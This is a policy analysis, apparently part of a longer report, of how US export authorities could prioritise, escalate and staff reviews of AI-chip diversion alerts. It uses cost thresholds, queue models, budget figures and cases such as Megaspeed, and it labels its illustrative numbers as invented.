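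The size of a stalled loan does not measure the cost of the delay, and Faisal had no reports of cancelled deals. If Zankore expected to earn 10% a year (an invented rate) on $3.1 billion, a six-month delay would cost it about $155 million. Lending in the region is still strong. Borrowers in Asia Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centers between January and 2 December 2026, up 45% from all of 2025, although they raised nearly all of it before the rule.

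A false alert could do further damage through loan terms. Bridge Data Centres, a company owned by Bain Capital, is seeking $6.6 billion for its Malaysian sites. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause that makes Bridge responsible for complying with US export controls and could let the lenders declare a default, Faisal reports. Bridge used to supply Megaspeed, Dina (2026) notes in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, so the banks had a particular reason for caution. If such clauses become common, a lender that hears of an unresolved alert might treat it as a breach.

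Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that an operator could lose a major customer and still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest. The damage may also continue after the suspicion ends. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings expect lenders and operators to stay cautious about new projects even if Washington reversed the rule immediately.

A wrong accusation against a Malaysian company could also cause diplomatic friction. BIS has warned that it may impose import restrictions or tougher licensing on countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, so Malaysia's government could see the accusation as a step toward punishing Malaysia and become less willing to let American officers inspect other sites. This harm can't sensibly be expressed in dollars.

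Buyers who tire of American checks might choose Chinese chips instead. IFP expects Huawei's production to fall well short of demand within China, so Huawei probably has few chips to spare for Malaysia now. If its output grows, more buyers could switch.

BIS would pay for its own inspectors, but the company subject to a response would pay most of the other costs. If BIS considered only its own budget, it would hold up shipments far too readily.

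### When an inspection is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability of diversion, *c* the cost of a check, and *L* the loss that the check would avert if the chips are being diverted. BIS pays *c* whether or not the suspicion is right. The expected benefit is *p* × *L*, so the check is worth making when

*p* > *c* / *L*.

In the table below, each diverted chip counts as a $30,000 loss and each inspection costs $200,000. Both figures are invented, and the probabilities for cases A, B and C are the illustrative scores given earlier.

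| Case (illustration) | Chips | Loss at stake | Threshold for inspecting | Probability of diversion | Expected gain after paying for the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | $15.4 million | 1.3% | 49% | $7.4 million |
| B | 20,000 | $600 million | 0.03% | 0.2% | $1.0 million |
| C | 8 | $240,000 | 83% | 90% | $16,000 |

All three cases justify an inspection. Case B is worth inspecting even though it is almost certainly innocent, because 20,000 chips are at stake and an inspection costs the same as it would for eight. Case C is almost certainly a diversion but only just meets the threshold. If the prior were 0.5% instead of 1%, its probability of being a diversion would fall to 82%, below the threshold.

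A cheaper check would suit case C better. A video call in which the operator reads out serial numbers might cost $2,000 (also an invented figure) and would be worth making at any probability above 0.8%. Leads about the reseller could still justify an in-person visit.

BIS may not have enough staff to inspect every case that clears the threshold. When it doesn't, expected gain is a better guide than the threshold, and by that measure case A ranks far ahead.

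### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold on a shipment works differently, because it does its harm only when the buyer is innocent. A smuggler also loses money, but BIS has no reason to count that as a cost. If *F* is the cost to an innocent buyer, a hold averts *L* with probability *p* and causes *F* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth imposing when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

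*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

Suppose the owner in case B has ordered another 20,000 chips, again worth $600 million, and a hold would cost an innocent owner $50 million. The threshold for a hold is 50 / 650, or 7.7%. Case B's probability is 0.2%, so BIS should inspect the site and let the shipment proceed.

This result doesn't depend much on the prior. Even if 10% of alerted cases were diversions, case B's probability would be only 2.2%. At the original prior, new evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 41 to justify the hold. An inspector's finding that the hall was empty would be strong enough, but another week of silence would not.

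A hold costs the owner $770,000 a day, so it takes about 65 days to cost $50 million. If the chance of diversion is 0.2%, BIS could justify a hold costing about $1.2 million, which is about a day and a half. That is long enough to send the site a test signal or call its manager, but too short for anything else.

The size of an order doesn't change how much evidence a hold requires if delays cost other buyers the same amount per chip. A cost of $50 million on 20,000 chips is $2,500 per chip. At that rate, the number of chips cancels out of the formula and the threshold for a hold is 7.7% for every order. Cases A and C would both be well above it. A large order does justify an inspection on weaker evidence than a small one, because an inspection costs about the same for either.

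Harsher responses need more proof. If BIS publicly blacklisted the owner in case B and the company lost $3 billion (also an invented figure) of business, the threshold would be 3,000 / 3,600, or 83%.

An inspection can also act as a penalty if news of it leaks. The threshold for a check that costs *c* whatever it finds, and also harms an innocent buyer by *F*, is (*c* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*). If a leak frightened case B's lenders and cost the owner $5 million, the threshold would rise from 0.03% to 0.86%, and the inspection would no longer be worth making. BIS therefore has a practical reason to keep its inspections quiet, in addition to its legal duty to protect companies' information.

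### How the price of a chip changes the decisions

The $30,000 is only a stand-in, so the table varies it and holds the other figures fixed to show which decisions depend on it. For each response, the table gives the threshold and then whether the case passes.

| Loss per chip (illustration) | Inspect A (49%) | Inspect B (0.2%) | Inspect C (90%) | Hold B's next order (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
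| $3,000 | 13%, yes | 0.33%, no | Over 100%, no | 45%, no |
| $10,000 | 3.9%, yes | 0.1%, yes | Over 100%, no | 20%, no |
| $30,000 | 1.3%, yes | 0.03%, yes | 83%, yes | 7.7%, no |
| $70,000 | 0.56%, yes | 0.01%, yes | 36%, yes | 3.4%, no |

A threshold over 100% means that the inspection would cost more than the chips are worth, even if BIS were certain. The decision in case C changes at about $27,800 per chip, very close to the assumed price, so that decision is not very reliable. The inspection decision changes at about $5,000 per chip in case B and about $800 in case A. Holding case B's next order would be justified only if the loss were at least about $1.2 million per chip. Anyone who believes each chip does that much damage would have to hold nearly every large order on the slightest doubt.

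The top row also covers cases where the chips have already left and an inspection can prevent only the next diversion. Preventing a tenth of a $30,000 loss is worth the same as preventing all of a $3,000 loss. Case A would still be worth inspecting at that value, but case B would not. Inspecting case B is worth the money only if it could save at least a sixth of the chips, or about 3,300.

### The 12 million line

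The thresholds so far treat all chips as equal, but a Blackwell chip is far more powerful than an H100. Total processing performance (TPP) accounts for this difference. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16 = 15,824. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each, which is close to the H100's figure. TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which also affects how well a chip trains and runs models.

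The November 2026 rule treats computing power as significant above a total of 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so it takes 759 of them to exceed that threshold. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the threshold at around 330 of Nvidia's B200s, which implies about 36,000 TPP each.

The line applies to the computing power that a data center supplies to restricted customers, whatever the size of the building. DataSection, a Japanese cloud company, plans to install 4,696 B200s near Bangkok for a US-based customer (Telecompaper, *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*). That is about 14 times the line, but the chips would count only if a restricted company used them. In Norway, ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 B200s through a Singapore subsidiary (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained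 access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). That is about six times the line, in a country with no special diversion rule. The operator would now need a license to continue, unless the chips run only product or video recommendations, which are exempt.

ByteDance's earlier use of those chips should not count as a diversion in any risk score. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster considers the new rule's claims about the legal status of older arrangements contestable.

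Twelve million TPP would be a poor cutoff for deciding which alerts BIS reviews first, even though officials have already chosen the number and companies are already counting toward it. If the chips in case A were H100s, they would total 8.1 million TPP and fall below the cutoff, although case A has the most expected diverted chips of the three. Case B, at 316 million TPP, would go to the top. A smuggler who knew the cutoff would also keep each batch to 700 chips.

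The line would work better as a safety net. BIS could require a person to review any case with more than 12 million TPP missing, however low its score, and rank everything else by expected loss. At the illustrative prices, 759 missing H100s are worth $22.8 million, so an inspection is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.9%. That is just below the 1% prior, so an average alert of this size would already be worth inspecting.

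### Adding up small holdings

A quantity threshold doesn't work if a buyer can stay under it by splitting an order. Suppose each server in the Singapore fraud case held eight H100s. A typical one of the 41 purchases would then have totaled about 2.8 million TPP, less than a quarter of the threshold. The running total would have crossed the threshold with the fifth purchase and reached nearly ten times the threshold by the last.

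BIS has added up holdings before. A Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, describes an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule that allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP per end user per calendar year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule never took effect in practice, but its counting method had two weaknesses to avoid. A buyer could have taken 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January, so a rolling twelve-month total would work better than a calendar-year one. The allowance was also per end user, so an owner with five shell companies might have claimed it five times.

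The November 2026 rule goes further by taking the ultimate parent company into account. It also adds up computing power across linked data centers, which share work over a network as if they were one site, and it applies when a site changes its customers after the chips arrive. A risk score should follow the same logic and keep a running total for each owner.

Adding up alerts also changes which checks are worth their cost. For one missing eight-chip server, a $200,000 inspection is worth its cost only at a probability above 83%. If ten such servers in ten separate alerts belong to one owner, a single visit could settle all of them. The loss at stake is then $2.4 million, and the threshold falls to 8.3%. If the ten servers were in ten cities, BIS would have to pay for ten visits, and the threshold would stay at 83%.

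The running total should exclude chips that start replying again and chips that the owner can show were scrapped or lawfully sold. A wrong match between two company names could also push an honest business over the threshold.

### Does harm rise in proportion to chips?

The thresholds are based on the assumption that 1,000 diverted chips do twice as much harm as 500. One objection is that eight chips can't train a leading AI model, while tens of thousands might, so the harm should be close to zero for small cases and rise sharply at some point. BIS applied that reasoning when it set the 26.9 million TPP exception well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

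The objection is weaker than it looks, because chips from different smugglers can end up in the same place. Suppose a Chinese laboratory needs 50,000 chips to build a model that would do $3 billion of harm, and BIS thinks it could get anywhere from 0 to 100,000 chips from other sources, with every number equally likely. A shipment of 500 chips makes the difference only if the laboratory would otherwise have between 49,500 and 50,000. The chance of that is 0.5%, so the shipment's expected harm is $15 million, or $30,000 per chip. A shipment of 1,000 chips is twice as likely to make the difference, so its expected harm is twice as large. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever a shipment is small compared with the uncertainty about the total. CSET suggests that a similar worry may have influenced the 2023 update to the chip rules, namely that Chinese companies would combine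 many weaker chips to train large models.

Proportional harm is a worse assumption when BIS knows who the buyer is. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a single server could be very useful to a military laboratory but make almost no difference to a large cloud company. BIS could allow for this by giving the loss a higher weight. If investigators had evidence that case C's server was going to a weapons institute, a weight of ten would raise the loss to $2.4 million and lower the inspection threshold from 83% to 8.3%. Officials would have to choose the weights by judgment, and should write them down before an alert arrives so that nobody can pick one to justify a decision already made.

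## How should alerts move up, and how many can export agencies review?

Escalating a case means moving it to a more thorough and resource-intensive level of review or action. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to ration the resource-intensive levels. It completed just over 1,440 end-use checks in a year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), or about 28 a week across 60 countries and every kind of controlled export. BIS will therefore have to settle most chip-tracking alerts without a visit.

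### A ladder from recheck to prosecution

No agency uses an escalation process like this one for chips. The first three steps and their time limits are proposals. The later steps use powers that BIS, its partner agencies and the Justice Department already have.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence needed | Time allowed | How the operator can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic recheck (proposed) | Chip designer's software | Any alert | 3 days | Get the chip to reply |
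| 2. Question to the operator (proposed) | Chip designer | The chip still fails | 5 working days | Send a repair record, outage notice or new address |
| 3. Remote proof (proposed) | Chip designer or BIS analyst | No answer, or one that conflicts with the records | 2 days | Show the machines live, or ask for a visit |
| 4. On-site visit | BIS officer, usually with the host government's agreement | A probability above the inspection threshold | 60 days to allow the visit, under a 2022 policy | Open the site and switch on the machines |
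| 5. BIS inquiry | BIS agents | Specific signs of a violation | No fixed limit | Hand over records, or contest a subpoena in court |
| 6a. Shipment hold | BIS, sometimes with customs | Depends on the type of hold | Up to 180 days for a temporary denial order, which BIS can renew | Reply to BIS, or appeal |
| 6b. Unverified List | BIS | BIS cannot confirm that the company is genuine | Until BIS can confirm it | Ask for removal and pass a check |
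| 7a. Entity List | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Indefinite | Ask the committee for removal |
| 7b. Criminal case | Justice Department | Proof beyond reasonable doubt at trial | Generally five years to bring charges | Trial and appeal |

A case can skip steps. A chip that answers a Hong Kong server in 2 milliseconds should go straight to agents, since questioning the operator first would only warn a smuggler. The question at step 2 should go to every site that fails the recheck. If only suspicious sites received it, they would know they were under suspicion.

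The question should call for something an analyst can check, such as the outage notice or the old and new serial numbers of a replaced board, which the designer can compare with its own records. A general question like "Is there a problem at your site?" invites a reassuring reply.

### Cheap checks first

CSET's cost study supports using signal timing as the first step and inspections at a later one. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario.

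A result that holds in every scenario doesn't depend on a single estimate of costs or smuggling rates, but it still depends on the ranges the team chose. Feldgoise says that signal timing still has serious limitations. A detected chip also hasn't necessarily been diverted, so someone has to find out why it failed. CSET recommends keeping physical inspections as a supplement for this purpose.

The result is plausible because a visit costs about the same at any site and gives an answer for only one day. At the invented $200,000 per inspection, checking an eight-chip server costs $25,000 per chip, while checking a hall of 20,000 chips costs $10 per chip. Inspections are therefore most competitive with signals at very large sites. Signals cost little to repeat, so a designer can send them every day.

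*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes the same order, with signal timing for initial detection and a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. It also warns that operators can stage a video walkthrough or generate one with AI. For example, a smuggler's accomplice could film someone else's racks.

Combining the video with the chips' signed replies would make the video harder to fake. During the call, the analyst could pick a server and ask the operator to unplug it for five minutes. If the right chips stop replying and then return, the server on video is probably the licensed one. An accomplice elsewhere could unplug the licensed server at the same time, so the analyst would still have to check that the reply times fit the approved site. This test works only on running servers, so a buyer whose servers are all in boxes would have to install one or accept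 a visit.

### Scheduled and unannounced visits

BIS often needs the host government's agreement to visit a data center abroad, and some governments have been slow to give it. Under an October 2022 policy, a government has 60 days to enable a check after BIS requests it, according to Senate testimony by Kevin Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official. If the government misses that deadline, BIS may put the unchecked company on the Unverified List, its public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy it couldn't confirm. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List.

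The deadlines give foreign governments a reason to cooperate, but they are far too long to catch chips in transit. In the New York case, servers worth $510 million allegedly left for China in about three weeks. A smuggler who learned of a check on day one would have two months to prepare for it.

Rehman cites nuclear inspections as a model for surprise visits. Many countries have signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that lets inspectors enter a location on 24 hours' notice, and sometimes on two hours' notice. These inspections show that short notice is workable, but the countries accepted it by treaty, and chip inspectors have no such treaty. BIS could require a buyer to consent to visits on two days' notice as a condition of its license, though that would not bind the buyer's government.

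Surprise visits can also cause problems when the operator is honest. The person with the keys may be away, or a cloud company may owe its customers notice before it lets an outsider near their machines, so an officer could fly to Jakarta and be unable to get in.

Inspectors can keep part of the surprise for the visit itself by waiting until they arrive to choose which servers to test. Suppose the 512 chips in case A sit in 64 servers, and 16 of those are dummies. An inspector who picks eight servers at random and asks the operator to switch them on has a 91% chance of choosing at least one dummy. Counting labels on all 64 would find none of them. BIS could also require the chips to reply every day between the request and the visit. Chips that left during the wait would then stop replying, although this wouldn't help with chips that had already gone or had never been switched on.

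If an honest company lets BIS inspect its site, BIS should at least give it written confirmation that the alert is closed, which it can show its lender.

### Holds, lists and appeals

"Holding a shipment" covers several powers. If the goods are leaving the United States, officers can detain them at the port. BIS reported over 700 detentions in a year, together worth more than $313 million. The average detention was worth about $447,000, less than the illustrative price of two AI servers.

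Detention doesn't work for servers that go from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia, but BIS can write to the seller and require a license for sales to a particular buyer. Where the November 2026 rule already requires a license, BIS can ask questions before it approves one. If BIS intends to refuse, the applicant generally has 20 days to respond to the reasons and, after a final refusal, 45 days to appeal.

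The harshest hold is a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from US-controlled goods for up to 180 days. BIS can issue one without hearing from the company first, but it must show that the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who recommends an outcome within ten working days.

The cost calculation put the threshold for a hold at 7.7%, but few people would call a 7.7% chance of diversion an imminent violation. At that level, BIS would have to use a milder hold, such as asking extra questions about a pending license. The score could not justify a BIS order by itself, because an order has to rest on facts the company can dispute, such as an invoice naming a buyer that doesn't exist.

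The Entity List has the opposite problem. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company by majority vote if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is acting, or might act, against US security or foreign policy interests. Removing it takes a unanimous vote, and BIS's ordinary appeals process doesn't cover that decision. The illustrative cost of a blacklisting implied a threshold of 83%, well above what "reasonable cause" suggests. BIS would be wise to require more evidence than the law does before it lists a company over a chip alert.

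The Unverified List is milder. Exporters cannot use license exceptions for a listed company, and they must get a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no license. But a listing can be weak evidence of misconduct. According to Kurland, 31 of the 63 parties that BIS added in 2023 were in China and went on the list because nobody had scheduled their checks in time. An analyst should not count such a listing as a past diversion when scoring a buyer or its reseller.

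Some members of Congress worry that failed or inconclusive end-use checks can lead BIS to put people on watch lists inaccurately or deny them export privileges. This concern appears in the findings of a proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June. The amendment isn't law, and its findings don't include a count of such errors.

A company on the Unverified List usually needs a successful check to get off it, so a shortage of officers keeps companies listed longer. An innocent buyer could agree to a visit at once and then wait months for an officer to come. One remedy would be to give BIS a deadline as well. If it didn't visit within, say, 60 days of the company's offer, it would have to suspend the listing or explain why not.

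Criminal cases are even slower. Liaw's court date in the New York case comes two years after the servers allegedly left for China. A conviction may deter other smugglers, but it won't recover the chips.

### What BIS has to work with

News stories about BIS's budget often mix up what the president requested, what a committee approved and what Congress enacted, so the table lists them separately. For fiscal year 2026, for example, the administration requested $303 million and Congress provided $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*.

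| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027, not enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS total | $191 million | $235 million | House committee: $450 million; Senate committee draft: $414 million |
| Enforcement | $86 million | $122 million | Request: $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | Request: 669 |

The 2027 committee figures come from the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* and a November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Both would be large increases, but BIS can't spend either amount yet. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and Congress will probably pass another lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Stopgap laws generally keep agencies at their existing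 funding. Agents hired after the second one ends would have only part of 2027 to learn the job before chip tracking could become compulsory.

Existing agents are overloaded. In mid-2025 BIS had about 150 criminal investigators with an average of 23 cases each, though another part of its budget request gives the average as 26 cases plus 19 leads. Agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically handle 6 to 10 cases. The 193 extra agents that BIS wanted for 2026 would have cut its average from 23 to about 10 if the total number of cases had stayed the same.

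Enforcement staff are still overloaded. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that they had "more cases and leads than they can handle." His testimony, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, is also the source for the 2026 and 2027 enforcement figures in the table. The 2027 request includes 290 more agents, which would bring the average to about eight cases per agent if the number of cases stayed the same. That number would probably rise, because more agents will open more cases.

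The officers who carry out checks abroad are scarcer. BIS counted 12 in its June 2025 request, based in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. Of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out for diversion risk, Singapore had a resident officer, while Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil did not. Agents based in the United States also travel to do some checks.

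Counts of these officers vary. In February 2026 Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees export controls, still put the number at 11 in *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*. By July Kessler was citing a baseline of 25 officials stationed overseas, which he wanted to raise to 65. The 25 may include posts that BIS had money for but hadn't filled. Even 65 officers would be few for short-notice visits, since many would cover several countries.

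The request would also fund 57 new analysts for the Office of Enforcement Analysis and 38 engineers, some of whom would testify as experts, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. For chip alerts, the analysts may matter more than the agents, because someone has to review a case before an agent can open it.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many analysts chip tracking would need. BIS grew from 403 funded positions to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but GAO found that it had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time. Planning one budget at a time is a poor way to prepare for chip tracking, which could bring in a steady stream of alerts.

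Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The fiscal year 2025 totals support him. Export enforcement cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, according to its head, David Peters, in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). But much of that money came from a few settlements with large companies, including $95 million from Cadence Design Systems. A smuggler's front company in a serviced office can rarely pay that much, so an agency that justified its budget by its fines would have a reason to neglect smugglers.

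### What Singapore can do that BIS can't

BIS's officer in Singapore can ask to see a server room, but Singapore's police and customs can search it. In February 2025 they searched 22 locations and arrested nine people over suspected server fraud.

Singapore's government has said that it isn't obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it does enforce its own laws, and lying to a supplier can be fraud there. BIS could therefore pass a case to Singapore as soon as an analyst found a false statement, even before deciding whether to ask for a visit. If the only evidence were chips that weren't reporting their location, BIS would have to rely on the operator's cooperation.

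### A week in an invented queue

Suppose BIS receives 200 cases a week and has eight analysts who each work 37.5 hours, for a total of 300 hours. A first review takes one hour, and the analyst reads the alert, the license and the operator's answer. A full review takes 12 hours, and the analyst traces the shipment, looks up the owners and speaks to the seller. These figures are invented.

First reviews take 200 hours. If 10% of the cases go on to full review, those 20 reviews take another 240 hours, for a total of 440. The office has only 300 hours, so after the first reviews it has 100 left, enough for eight full reviews.

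In general, if *N* cases arrive, *H* hours are available, a first review takes *a* hours and a full one takes *b*, the largest share that the office can send up is

(*H* / *N* − *a*) / *b*.

Here that is (1.5 − 1) / 12, or about 4.2%.

If the office sent up 10% anyway, the backlog would grow by 12 cases a week, reaching 120 after ten weeks and more than 600 after a year. If analysts worked in order of arrival, a case that joined the backlog at ten weeks would wait 15 weeks for a full review, and the chips could have been moved by then.

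Sending up exactly eight a week would also cause trouble. Cases arrive unevenly, and some take 30 hours instead of 12. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average time from joining the line to a finished review is

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

The office can finish about 8.3 full reviews a week. If eight alerts arrive each week, the average time from arrival to finished review is three weeks, compared with about three days if six arrive. Leaving some hours free lets the office react when a chip turns up in Hong Kong.

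It would make more sense for analysts to take the highest-ranked cases each week and return the rest to be ranked again. A case might rise because its chips failed to respond for another month, or drop out because they responded. After a fixed period, the office could close cases that never reached the top, but it should record them as "not reviewed". Recording them as innocent would distort the likelihood ratios and hide the shortage from managers, as the caps on alerts did at U.S. Bank.

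### Four ways to shorten the line

The next table compares different changes to the same invented queue. It assumes that 20 cases still need a full review each week and that nobody clears a real diversion by mistake.

| Change (illustration) | Hours for first reviews | Full reviews possible | Hours needed for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 8 | 440 |
| Four more analysts (450 hours in all) | 200 | 20 | 440 |
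| Rechecks and questions clear half the cases | 100 | 16 | 340 |
| Software cuts a full review to 6 hours | 200 | 16 | 320 |
| The last two together | 100 | 33 | 220 |

Twelve analysts would be enough for this queue, about a fifth of the 57 new analysts in the 2027 request. They would have a lot of other work, because BIS also handles evasion by Russia and Iran and processed over 45,000 license applications in 2024.

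Software alone would clear the queue only if it cut a full review from 12 hours to 5. Much of that work is clerical. A program could gather the license, export filings and company records into one file in date order, and current AI models could draft the summary. The analyst would still need links to the original documents, because a mistaken match between two company names would look as convincing in a summary as a correct one.

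BIS may not be ready for this. Kamlager-Dove described its IT systems as outdated, and Peters listed advanced analytics among the things BIS would buy with new funding. A better analysis tool won't help much if analysts have to copy serial numbers between systems by hand.

Even if software saved hours, analysts would spend most of their time on innocent cases. If 1% of alerts were real diversions, an analyst who did 25 first reviews a week would see one about once a month. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, and airport security agencies deal with this by projecting fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. BIS could similarly add a few invented cases, or disguised old ones, to each analyst's pile. It could also rotate analysts between first and full reviews, so that everyone sometimes saw how a suspicious case turned out.

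**First review by the companies.** BIS would have fewer alerts to review if chip designers cleared up routine faults and sent it only the rest, as suggested earlier. Designers would know, for example, which software update had made a thousand chips stop reporting. They would also bear the cost of this work, which gives them a reason to make the checks reliable.

BIS can limit the companies' conflict of interest by deciding in advance what evidence is enough to close an alert. A chip designer could close one if the chip later sent a valid reply from the approved site, or if a repair record matched the new serial number. It would have to send every other alert to BIS, even if the customer was well known or had a good explanation.

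BIS would also need to check the cases that companies close. Suppose that in the invented queue, companies cleared 150 of the 200 cases each week and BIS reopened a random 5% of those, spending an hour on each. The reopened cases would take 7.5 hours, the 50 remaining first reviews 50 hours, and the 20 full reviews 240 hours, for a total of 297.5 hours, which just fits. If the sample showed that a company was closing alerts without a valid reply or a matching repair record, BIS could take first review away from that company, and its cases would return to BIS's queue.

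## Should vetted data centers get lower priority?

A trusted operator is a data center company that a government vets in advance and then treats more lightly. US programs already give trusted companies easier licenses or fewer cargo examinations, and BIS could use the same status to give a company's chip-tracking alerts lower priority. That would make sense for small anomalies at recently vetted sites but would be a mistake for large ones, because the operators most likely to pass vetting also hold the most chips.

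### What vetting adds to a score

Before any alert arrives, vetting gives an analyst a record of who owns the company, where its data halls are and who rents the machines. Finding this out later could take hours.

Vetted status is also evidence about an alert. Suppose that 30% of innocent alerts come from vetted sites but only 5% of real diversions do (both invented figures). Vetted status then has a likelihood ratio of one-sixth, which lowers a 1% prior probability of diversion to about 0.17%. In the invented queue of 200 cases a week, about 60 would come from vetted sites. If software rechecked 54 of those and analysts opened a random six, the office would save 54 hours a week and could do 12 full reviews instead of eight. The 54 cases would include a real diversion about once every 11 weeks.

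A vetted operator also has more to lose than a front company set up for one deal, because getting caught could end its vetted status. With the earlier figures of a $10,000 profit and a $30,000 loss per chip, a 25% chance of seizure was enough to make smuggling unprofitable. If getting caught also meant losing a status worth $200,000 for each diverted chip, a chance of about 4% would be enough.

Both arguments weaken if smugglers seek vetted status by applying for it or buying a company that has it. If vetted sites accounted for 30% of both diversions and innocent alerts, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and vetted status would be useless as evidence.

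### The programs that exist

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Validated End User (VEU) program in 2007, which lets exporters ship listed goods to an approved foreign buyer without applying for a license each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the program to data centers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that operators meet the requirements up front, and exporters can then ship under one general authorization. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS may ask for detailed information about an applicant's customers, security and compliance procedures, and the host government must assure the United States that the technology will be safe. Officials from several departments, including State, Defense and Energy, decide which applicants to approve.

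The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split this program into two tiers. A company headquartered in the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" status and put advanced chips in approved facilities almost anywhere outside China and other embargoed countries. Companies from most other places could get only "national" status, which covered one country at a time, according to JD Supra. BIS never enforced the rule, but CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the vetting guidelines for both tiers were still in the regulations in late August 2026. In November BIS formally removed most of what the Diffusion Rule had added. The 2024 data center program came from a separate rule, so it probably survives in its original form, but an operator would be wise to ask BIS before relying on it.

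The November rule also treats some buyers more lightly, by exempting US-headquartered companies from the five-country license requirement. A foreign subsidiary qualifies if its ultimate parent company is American. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, or whoever moves the chips later, has to report the transaction. The exemption requires no vetting of the buyer's security or conduct. The reports will still be useful for triage because they should identify the company that received the chips. But BIS should not treat an American headquarters as evidence of innocence, because many of the prosecuted smuggling cases involved companies with American addresses.

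Customs agencies have the longest experience with trusted companies. The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, run by U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), offers importers and carriers fewer examinations if they meet its security standards. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that CBP was reducing scrutiny after reviewing a company's paperwork, before it had visited most members to check that the security measures existed. In 2017 GAO found that members' shipments did not consistently get fewer examinations than non-members' shipments. CBP blamed errors in its data, which left it unable to show that members were getting the promised benefit. Neither audit established whether members smuggled less than other traders, which is the comparison a chip risk score would need.

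### What Megaspeed was vetted for

The best-known credential of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was a quick approval from Nvidia, not from BIS. According to customs data reported by Thairath, more than half of the Nvidia chips it had imported by November 2025 were Blackwells, which the United States bars from export to China. Senator Tom Cotton (2025), citing a New York Times investigation, said that Megaspeed's purchases in 2024, when it was about a year old, equaled nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data center sales.

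The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official timeline in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers did an on-site end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges in the statement.

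Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, which it still stood by last month, it said reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has said investigators "debunked" the diversion claims last year. But the Malaysian ministry said on 13 November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and was checking with customs whether they had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

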